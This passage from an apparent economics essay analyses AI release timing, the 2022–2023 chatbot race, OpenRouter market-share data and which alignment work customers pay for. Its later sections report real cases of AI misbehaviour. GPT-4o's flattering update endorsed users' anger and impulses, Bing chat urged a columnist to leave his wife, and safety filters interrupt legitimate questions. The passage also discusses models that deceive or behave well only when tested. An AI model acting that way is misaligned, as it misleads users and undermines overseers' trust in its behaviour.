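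In the experiment, nobody gets the prize when the winner has a setback. If it passed to the other player instead, much as customers might leave a developer whose model had failed them, the game would again reward quality when the risk was high enough. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect 65 points, up from 5 under the original rule. Matching the rival's risks would bring only 39. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, the careful player could expect 15 points and the one who matched the rival 66. On these payoffs, always choosing Safe is better than matching the rival once the maximum risk exceeds about 45 percent. For a careful developer to benefit in the same way, its rival's haste must be likely to cause visible failures, and customers must be free to switch.

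The models differ more seriously in how rivals affect each other's profits. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, any progress by one firm lowers the other's profit. In the model of Dutta and colleagues, the firm with the lesser product gains when the better one improves further, so it has less reason to chase its rival. Firms with identical products earn no profits, so they have almost nothing to lose in a disaster and much to gain from getting ahead. If this carries over to AI, developers whose models are nearly identical would be the hardest to slow down.

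Differentiation doesn't remove the shared danger, because the firm with the better product still gains by moving further ahead. The kind of improvement matters more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can raise their profits only by advancing the capabilities that bring disaster closer. A developer could also earn more by spending three months making an existing model more reliable, which would not necessarily provoke its rival into going faster.

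## Claude, ChatGPT and Bard, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 and 2023, four companies each had to decide when to release a chatbot while watching the others. Much of what is known about their reasons comes from interviews and unnamed staff, some speaking years later, but the order of events is fairly clear.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring or summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes training the first Claude and holds it back |
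| Mid-November 2022 | Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reach OpenAI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces Bing chat and opens it to a limited number of users |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude, and OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |

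### Why Anthropic declined to be first

Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022. They were in awe of Claude, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous but worried about the consequences. According to Singh's *Anthropic*, some employees feared that releasing Claude would lead other developers to rush out their own chatbots with little testing. The models of preemption don't account for this concern, because the firms in them care about a rival's haste only when it reduces their own profits.

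Anthropic explained its timing in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's release. It said it had decided to use the model for safety research first, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also described a risk in waiting too long, since careful researchers who fall far behind the frontier can't study the models that matter most.

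In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. By February 2026 he was more definite. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said that Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build these systems safely. He said that once another company had released a chatbot, the race had begun and Anthropic could release its own. He thought that the decision had probably gained the world a few months, but called it "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Perrigo estimates that it cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

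In 2022, OpenAI's staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting quoted by Willison (2023), but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Since OpenAI's own staff didn't foresee this demand, Amodei probably didn't know how much he was giving up either.

Anthropic could afford to go without revenue partly because it had raised $580 million in April 2022, in a round led by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT was released. Anthropic spent the months before that release on internal safety tests. Singh reports that a few partners, including the workspace company Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo, had been testing Claude for months when Anthropic launched it in March 2023.

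### Why OpenAI hurried

OpenAI had most of the pieces of a chatbot by the autumn of 2022. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah in June 2026, that some employees were building a "super-assistant", that the co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface, and that the company had at one point considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. After the rumours about Anthropic reached OpenAI, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and they released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

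If this account is right, ChatGPT's release is a clear case of preemption. No chatbot of this kind was on the market, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three and a half months earlier than it might have otherwise because it feared being second.

OpenAI was far from sure that ChatGPT was a good product. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, told CNBC that weeks before the launch, executives had spent an entire meeting debating whether to release it (OODA Loop, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*). Some doubted it was worth their time. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes that nobody there had been "that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it.

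These doubts make it more plausible that news of a rival was the deciding factor, since the product itself had not persuaded everyone. But a company might also release an unimpressive chatbot quietly because it sees the release as a low-risk experiment.

### Whether the restraint delayed the race

Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months is compatible with the Reuters account that Claude's existence made OpenAI go faster, because each compares what happened with a different alternative.

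If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public would have seen a chatbot like ChatGPT about three months earlier, so holding Claude back gained time. But if OpenAI had never heard of Claude, it might have waited until March 2023 to release a chatbot. If so, Claude's existence sped up the race by about as much as Anthropic's restraint had delayed it.

Both comparisons involve guesswork. A summer release by a little-known company might not have caused the same excitement, and 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users. OpenAI had only considered the March date, and it or another company could have moved sooner for other reasons. In a stronger version of the story, someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and ChatGPT was partly an attempt to match it. People who follow AI safety were speculating about this in March 2023. The four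 people who spoke to Reuters described rumours of a project, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration would be.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. A costly signal is an action that shows a firm's intentions because a firm with other intentions would not accept the loss it involves. They argued that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released a similar product, showed that it wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. Helen Toner, one of the researchers, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

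Hardly anyone could see this signal when it might have helped. Few people outside the industry had heard of Claude in November 2022. OpenAI learned that Anthropic had a chatbot, but there is no sign it knew that Anthropic meant to hold it back. If Anthropic had publicly promised not to release first, OpenAI might have had a reason to keep to its March date. But Anthropic would also have been telling every developer that a powerful chatbot was possible, which was much of what it wanted to avoid, and OpenAI might not have believed the promise.

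### Why Google hurried

Google was in a different position because by February 2023 ChatGPT had been on the market for ten weeks. Google had introduced a suitable language model, LaMDA, in 2021. In December 2022 Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Like the incumbent in Dutta and colleagues' model, Google could also protect existing profits by waiting, but that reason for delay disappeared once OpenAI released ChatGPT.

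On 6 February Google announced Bard with an advertisement in which the chatbot listed discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard wrongly claimed that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope took the first one in 2004, according to Quartz. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay noticed the error. *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) reports that on 8 February shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9 percent, which took about $100 billion off its market value. Google replied that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing. It said it was starting a programme with outside testers that week, which was too late to catch the error. PC Gamer's *Google's new AI didn't do a racism*, which quotes the reply, called it an attempt to present an embarrassment favourably.

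The $100 billion fall in Google's market value is a poor measure of what haste cost the company. Reuters, as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Google Loses $100 Billion in Market Value*, attributed the fall to the error and to a disappointing company event, which fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose by 3 percent on the news that it would build ChatGPT into Bing and Office, according to The Conversation. Investors who thought Google was too slow might have sold its shares if it had announced nothing. The error also did not prove that Bard needed three more months of work, since someone checking the advertisement could have caught it in minutes.

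The most obvious of Google's possible reasons not to wait was the threat to its search business. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could make many searches unnecessary. Commentators asked whether this was Google's "Kodak moment", after the camera company that digital photography ruined, although The Conversation said the comparison could be overstated. A threat to existing profits makes delay look expensive, but a rushed chatbot helps only if it keeps some users who would otherwise leave, and an unreliable one may not.

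Habit was another reason to hurry. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and people who got used to asking it questions might not come back to Google. In the earlier example of a lone firm, losing customers at a rate of 80 percent a year raises the improvement needed to justify a three-month delay from about 5 percent to 28 percent.

The feared shift of search users to Microsoft hardly happened. The web-traffic firm StatCounter put Bing's share of worldwide searches at 3.4 percent at the end of 2023, up less than one percentage point since Microsoft had added the chatbot. ChatGPT did keep a large audience, so Google was right to worry that people's search habits would change, though perhaps not that they would switch to Bing.

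Investors also wanted to see an answer to ChatGPT, and Google could announce one before the product was ready. The public couldn't use Bard until 21 March, so Google hurried the announcement more than the release. In principle, announcing early lets a company that is behind reassure investors and customers while it keeps improving the product. Google lost much of that benefit by demonstrating the unfinished version.

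Whether Google was a follower is also debatable. It was late with a general chatbot, but neither Google nor Microsoft had yet put one into its search engine, and Google made its announcement a day before Microsoft. If Google thought of chatbot search as a separate product, it still had a reason to preempt Microsoft.

### Bing's erratic conversations

Microsoft had much less to lose because it held only a small share of the search market. It also had access to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that he wanted to make Google "dance". Microsoft's demonstration of Bing chat contained errors too, including misstated figures from a company's accounts, but critics didn't find them until the following week.

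The more memorable failures came in long conversations. On 16 February Kevin Roose, a columnist for the New York Times, published a two-hour exchange in which Bing chat called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users reported insults and threats. The next day Microsoft limited each chat to five questions, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model.

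Microsoft could contain Bing's fault within a day and suffered little lasting harm, which supports the case for releasing early and fixing problems later. Competitors that released later could also learn from the episode. When Google opened Bard the following month, it limited the length of conversations from the start, possibly because of what had happened to Bing. But users could see both Bard's error and Bing's outbursts for themselves, so neither case provides much evidence about harm to third parties.

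### Claude as a follower

Anthropic was also a follower, releasing Claude three and a half months after ChatGPT. The extra time didn't give Anthropic a clear lead in quality, because OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on the same day. In the model of Dutta and colleagues, the first mover's product doesn't improve while the follower catches up, but OpenAI had continued to improve its own.

Anthropic was also slow to open Claude to the public. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* dates the first public release, with Claude 2, to July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT. Amodei attributes the loss of the consumer lead to the 2022 decision, but some of that lead may have been lost in 2023, when keeping Claude from the public could no longer prevent a race.

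Anthropic took about three years to catch up, according to Reuters. In late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI succeed with them. An update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shifted the competition in its favor in late 2025. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, up from $10 billion for all of 2025, and investors then valued the company at $965 billion, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI in March, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026). OpenAI disputes the revenue comparison. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the share that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves out its partner's share.

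Anthropic's growth has not been steady since then. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this growth disappointing and linked it to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of rivals.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 may have contributed to this success in two ways. Many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic meant what it said, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that the company's emphasis on safety has helped it win large business customers. Losing the consumer market to ChatGPT also gave Anthropic more reason to concentrate on businesses, which later bought Claude Code. But the success came three years and several generations of models after the decision, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic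 had released Claude first, when it might have won both markets.

Anthropic's restraint is famous partly because the company survived and became one of the most valuable in the world. A developer that held back a good model and then ran out of money would probably be forgotten, just as failed pioneers were missing from the early studies of market entry.

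## A marketplace for AI models: how long a better version stays ahead

Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, but individual model versions gain and lose customers within weeks. The most detailed record of this comes from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every AI company. A buyer there can switch to a rival's model by changing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, by Yukun Zhang, Tianyang Zhang and Qiqi Xu, uses OpenRouter's data to measure how fast a version's share of revenue shrinks.

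### Measuring a version's lead

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the weekly sales of 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings. They multiplied each version's tokens by its posted prices to get its revenue. They counted a version as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it was released.

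No single test provides a common scale for comparing the capability of versions from different years, because old tests become too easy. The researchers therefore combined 40 sets of test results. Their statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Some versions were given both older and newer tests, which makes it possible to place all versions on the same scale. One unit is the standard deviation among paid models, and the best version on sale improved by about one unit a year.

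In their model of demand, buyers weigh capability against price, add preferences of their own and pick one version. An extra unit of capability multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. A version's weights don't change after release, so it loses ground whenever its rivals improve. Its share decays at the rate

θ · (1 − s) · g

where θ is buyers' sensitivity to capability, g is the yearly growth in rivals' capability and s is the version's own share of the market. The estimates are 2.74 for θ, 1.03 for g and 1.6 percent for s. They give a rate of 2.8 a year, which would leave the version with 6 percent of its original share after twelve months.

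### Half the share in twelve weeks

The actual decline was slightly faster. Counting from the end of a four-week launch period, the median frontier version lost half its revenue share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and 96 percent in a year.

Newer versions from other developers accounted for about four fifths of the loss. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions more than six months old keep the same appeal as long as their prices don't change. A fall in the share of these old versions then measures how much the alternatives have improved. The result barely changes with any cut-off between three and ten months. With a cut-off of a year, rivals account for only about half of the loss, but the marketplace then has no suitable old versions in its first year.

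The speed of the decline depends on what buyers use the model for. For each use, the table shows how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of tokens, how long it should take according to the formula, and how much share it loses in three months at the measured rate.

| Use | Measured half-life (weeks) | Predicted half-life (weeks) | Share lost in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 | 12 | 65% |
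| Technology | 14 | 17 | 47% |
| Finance | 19 | 15 | 38% |
| Role-play | 29 | 18 | 27% |
| Health | 38 | 22 | 21% |
| Translation | No decline | 22 | 0% |

Programmers are the most sensitive to capability and replace their models fastest. The formula is right on average across the study's twelve uses, but it fails for translation. Translators' software keeps adopting a version for most of its first year, which hides any later decline. About 12 percent of translation tokens in 2026 came from versions more than a year old, compared with 0.2 percent in programming.

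Competition rarely lowers the prices of existing versions. Posted prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weeks in which a paid version was on sale, and for widely used versions they rose as often as they fell. This differs from Shaked and Sutton's model, in which competition between two equal products drives their prices down to cost. On OpenRouter, a developer that matches a rival's model can probably still sell its own at a profit, because buyers don't regard the two as identical.

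### Why revenue can hold steady

A version can lose almost all of its share without losing much revenue if the market is growing fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among the 28 frontier versions that were still selling after a year, the median version had lost 91 percent of its share but only 8 percent of its revenue.

Few developers can expect that much growth. OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. If the market had grown only as fast as those two companies, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. The 28 versions also exclude those that developers withdrew within a year, which lost share faster.

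### How buyers switch

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Buyers took up all three models within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while usage of rivals' models showed no obvious change. Usage of the other two models, both from Google, grew quickly with no visible drop in usage of other models.

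Claude 3.7 Sonnet also stayed ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in usage, although it cost more than twice as much per input token and scored 60 percent on a coding test where Gemini scored 73 percent. Google was limiting how much buyers could use Gemini at the time, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, Fradkin concludes that models are horizontally differentiated, meaning buyers disagree about which is best even at the same price.

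Different time frames may explain why Fradkin's observations seem to conflict with the finding that rivals take four fifths of a version's lost share. Fradkin looked at a few weeks around single releases, while Zhang and colleagues added up losses over a year. A leading version faces a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks, and each may take too little share to notice. The biggest single loss can come from the developer's own next version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had earned more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter, lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of its successor's release. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a developer's versions to compete more closely with one another, the loss to successors rose from 14 percent of the total to 36 percent, though rivals remained the main cause.

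Fradkin found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, but an app serves many people, each of whom may use only one model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more than half of the firms buying models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest put over 90 percent of their usage on one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found something similar on OpenRouter, where only 36 percent of applications used two or more models in a month.

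Most buyers rely on one model at a time but are willing to replace it. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60 percent of its tokens that month. According to Demirer and colleagues, the same ten had about 30 percent in September and none in February, before developers had released any of them. A follower's model has to become a customer's main one to earn much, because occasional tests bring in little.

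*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) identifies groups of early users on OpenRouter who kept using a model far longer than people who joined later. Such loyalty would favour the first developer to serve those users well, who may not be the first to release a model.

### What three more months can earn

These rates hurt both a first mover that relies on its lead and a follower that waits to build something better. If the market isn't growing, a frontier version's lifetime revenue is worth only about five months of sales at the rate it reaches four weeks after launch. A more capable version earns more in each of those months, but its share still shrinks at about the same rate.

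The demand formula shows how much improvement would justify a three-month delay. Suppose the follower releases only once, has a small share and discounts future income at 10 percent a year. If its model doesn't improve during the delay, the follower loses about half of its lifetime revenue. To make up for the loss in a market of constant size, the model has to improve by 0.27 units, slightly more than the best version on sale typically improves in three months. If the market nearly triples every year, 0.18 units is enough, because more of the sales come later.

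Applied to the measured rates, Dutta and colleagues' rule gives a best wait for the follower of three and a half months, assuming a discount rate of 20 percent and Zhang and colleagues' central estimate of 3.2 a year for a version's decline. The best wait would be less than three months for a programming model and about eight for a role-play model. These figures are only a rough guide because the rule assumes a single rival and one release per firm, but they suggest that a three-month wait is reasonable for many products.

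The knowledge a developer gains from building a version stays useful longer than the version itself. When a release put a developer further ahead of its main competitors, its extra lead in capability shrank from 0.51 units to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. This rate is uncertain because only 47 such releases are available. Three months spent on better data or training methods can therefore help with several later versions, whereas perfecting one version for that long gives only a brief advantage.

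### Releasing again and again

A developer can also release now and again in three months, if the interim release is worth its cost. Suppose that three equal developers share the market, that rivals keep their versions up to date, and that profit is 60 percent of revenue. If a developer's current version is three months old, the estimates above imply that an extra release now would bring in profit equal to about 1.4 percent of the market's yearly revenue. The release would lose money if it cost more than that. The true limit is somewhat lower because buyers take weeks to switch.

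In Zhang and colleagues' model of the market, two developers each decide every month whether to release a new version or wait. Research advances steadily, and each new version is as good as current research allows. A developer that waits saves the cost of a release, but its old version falls further behind. A version two months newer than its rival sells about 62 percent more.

If both developers released in the same month, each would pay the full cost without getting ahead, so they take turns being the first mover and the follower. The table also shows how often they would release if they maximized their joint profit, or if a planner chose the dates to maximize profits and buyers' benefits together.

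| Cost of a release (% of yearly market revenue) | Releases per developer per year | Months after the rival's release | Releases for joint profit | Releases for profits and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 to 3 | No stable pattern | – | 1.5 to 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5 | 1.1 | 4 |

Leading developers release about four to six times a year, which fits the low costs. Training a frontier model costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion, or a few tenths of a percent to a few percent of the leading developers' combined revenue in 2025. At some costs in this range, the marketplace model has no stable pattern, so it doesn't give a firm prediction.

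At every cost level, the developers release more often than would maximize their joint profit, because each wants to take customers from the other. But they release less often than would be best for themselves and their buyers together, since buyers get much of the benefit of a better model without paying for it. This comparison leaves out harm to outsiders. If each release puts them at enough risk, the best number of releases could be lower than the number the developers choose.

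Developers in the model also cannot rush a release. Every version is as good as research allows on its release date, so they never have to decide whether to test a finished version for longer.

### The one-week gap

Anthropic earned more than any other developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. It released eight of the 30 frontier versions between February 2024 and May 2026, and its median release came a week after a rival's frontier release. Zhang and colleagues suggest that part of what rivals seem to gain may reflect Anthropic's response to them.

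A week is far too short to train a better model. If Anthropic was responding to a rival, it could only have chosen when to release a model that was already finished or nearly so. A short gap is therefore not evidence that Anthropic improved its models in response to the rival's latest release.

It could also be a coincidence. Rivals released the other 22 frontier versions, or about one every five weeks. If all the dates were random, the median gap would be between three and four weeks, and a median of one week would happen perhaps one time in twenty. That suggests the timing was not a coincidence, but eight releases is a small sample, and it contains fewer independent dates if Anthropic released any of those versions together.

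Developers may also aim for the same dates. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a burst of releases around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, when Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu AI and several Western developers introduced models. It attributes the burst to developers expecting their rivals to release then, but doesn't test this against other explanations. Shared target dates would produce short gaps between releases even if no developer was reacting to a particular release.

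If the pattern is real, the most plausible explanation seems to be that developers hold finished models until a rival releases one, but release dates alone can't establish that. A better test would compare the time between the end of training and release. If developers do hold models back, that interval should end unusually often just after a rival's release.

### Large firms and consumers

OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch. It doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT and similar apps, so its rates probably don't apply to the whole market.

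Large companies seem to move more slowly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at some of the world's largest companies. Its report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, says that many companies still use older OpenAI models because these "work well enough", and that switching is becoming more costly. The firm is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes.

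Executives may also underestimate how hard it is to change AI suppliers. In a survey by the software company Zapier, reported by Pipeline, 89 percent believed they could switch within four weeks. Among those who had tried, 58 percent said the move had failed or taken much more effort than expected. Zapier sells software that connects different suppliers' products, so it has an interest in warning companies about dependence on one supplier.

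But a late entrant can win large customers without persuading them to drop their current supplier. TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the favorites for enterprise users right now* reports that 81 percent of companies in the a16z survey were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports a separate survey of about 500 businesses, in which the share using Claude rose from 21 to 48 percent in the year to March 2026. OpenAI's share fell only from 62 to 56 percent between September 2025 and March 2026.

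Developers therefore have stronger reasons both to release early and to take longer to improve a model when their customers are large companies. A first mover can keep such a customer for longer after a better product appears, and a follower that wins the customer can also keep it for longer. Because large companies put so much effort into testing and installing a model, a follower also has more reason to make sure its model works well before they try it.

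There is less evidence on consumers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people, most of them comfortable with technology, and found that active users had an average of 2.8 chat assistants. Among Claude's users, 31 percent had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9 percent of ChatGPT's. Only 14 people had switched to Claude, but the result suggests that a later product can attract people who started with ChatGPT.

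When a company releases a new model, it usually makes that model the default in its own consumer app, so the old version can lose most of its users within days even though the company keeps them all. A company with a large audience can therefore release an improvement a few months late and still reach the same people, as long as they haven't left in the meantime.

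## Alignment work that customers pay for and alignment work they do not

A follower that takes three more months can use the time for many kinds of improvement, but customers will pay for only some of them. The same is true of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment work makes a model more useful to its buyers, so a developer will do it to win sales. Other alignment work mainly reduces harm to third parties, so the developer pays for work that mostly benefits others.

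### Training models to follow instructions

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it released in 2020, to predict the next word in text from the internet. The model often continued a request instead of carrying it out. For example, when asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories.

OpenAI's alignment team set out to fix this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

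1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 requests, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The team then trained GPT-3 by trial and error on about 31,000 requests to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

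The contractors compared the models on requests from customers whose data the team had not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing a document, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

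Training the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2 percent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Its main drawback was that it did worse on some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax." Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss. The researchers warned that developers might not adopt an alignment method with a high tax.

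Developers adopted this method. OpenAI used a similar one for ChatGPT, and in 2025 it was still training ChatGPT's models first on example answers and then on reward signals. Developers need no persuading to do this work, because a chatbot without it would be hard to sell.

But the same training did little to protect outsiders. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse.

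### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Customers' approval can also make a product worse for the customers themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

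OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

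The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began to restore the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update broke OpenAI's own published rules for its models, which include a section against sycophancy.

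Ratings of single answers did not prevent this harm, even though it fell on users, whom the market might be expected to protect. The ratings record whether someone liked an answer, and bad advice can be pleasant to read. Three more months of training on the same ratings could have made the model worse. Two days of wider use, however, exposed a fault that the earlier tests had missed, which gave OpenAI enough reason to withdraw the update. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when users' ratings are good.

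### Misuse and hidden deception

When a developer stops its model from helping with a cyberattack, the attacker's intended victims benefit. Paying customers may be worse off, because a filter for dangerous requests also stops some harmless ones. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic announced that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

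Fewer interruptions could mean that Anthropic's filters had become more accurate, or that they let more dangerous requests through. A customer with harmless questions can't easily tell which, and is better off either way. Developers therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to reduce false alarms than to catch every real attack.

Research on deception faces a different problem, because buyers can't distinguish a model that deceives them successfully from an honest one, and so won't pay more for the honest one. A deceptive model might hide its mistakes, or behave well only when it detects a test. By OpenAI's account, at the time of the GPT-4o episode the company used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

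OpenAI was already willing to delay a product over concerns about misuse, though customers don't pay for work to prevent it. Developers may do such work because they fear regulation or scandal, or because their staff believe in it. How much they do then depends on those motives, and extra sales do little to increase it.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

If safety improved automatically as models became more capable, it would matter less who paid for it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does. The study gave 26 chat models a capability score, the single number that best summarized their results on 12 ordinary tests, and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings match exactly, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

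| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that an AI judge prefers | 79% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) | −28% to −43% |
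| Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventures | −50% |
| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. The first four benchmarks in the table therefore track capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general progress as progress on safety. They criticize Google DeepMind for reporting a benchmark that had a 77 percent correlation with capability as a measure of safety.

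Developers will raise the scores at the top of the table anyway, because the same improvements sell models. Raising the scores at the bottom takes deliberate work. The result for biological weapons is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more of its dangerous parts. The result for flattery is more surprising. The researchers found nearly the same correlation in base models, which have not yet been trained on people's approval, so it probably doesn't arise just because the more capable chat models had more of that training.

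These figures describe models from 2024, and newer training methods may produce different ones. They also don't directly show what customers value. For example, a shop that uses a chatbot to answer shoppers' questions will pay for resistance to jailbreaks because it doesn't want strangers getting the chatbot to offer absurd discounts.

### How a follower divides its extra months

An example with invented numbers shows why a longer wait does not necessarily reduce external harm. A rival has released its model, and the follower can spend each extra month either on quality that buyers notice or on preventing external harm. Successive months of quality work add 20, 14, 9, 6, 4 and 2 to its profit. The expected external harm would be 48 if it released today, and each month of prevention halves the remaining harm. The follower also loses a fixed amount for every month of delay, so it takes another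 month only if the gain exceeds this loss.

| Share of external harm the follower pays for | Loss per month of delay | Months on quality | Months on prevention | External harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 0 | 48 |
| None | 5 | 4 | 0 | 48 |
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 48 |
| 25% | 8 | 3 | 0 | 48 |
| 50% | 8 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| 100% | 8 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

Across the first three rows, the follower loses less by delaying, as it might if customers were slower to switch to the rival. It waits up to two months longer and releases a better product, but outsiders are no safer. If quality work also raised the external harm by 10 percent a month by making the model more useful to attackers, the longer wait would leave outsiders worse off, since the harm would grow from 48 to 64 after three months and to 77 after five.

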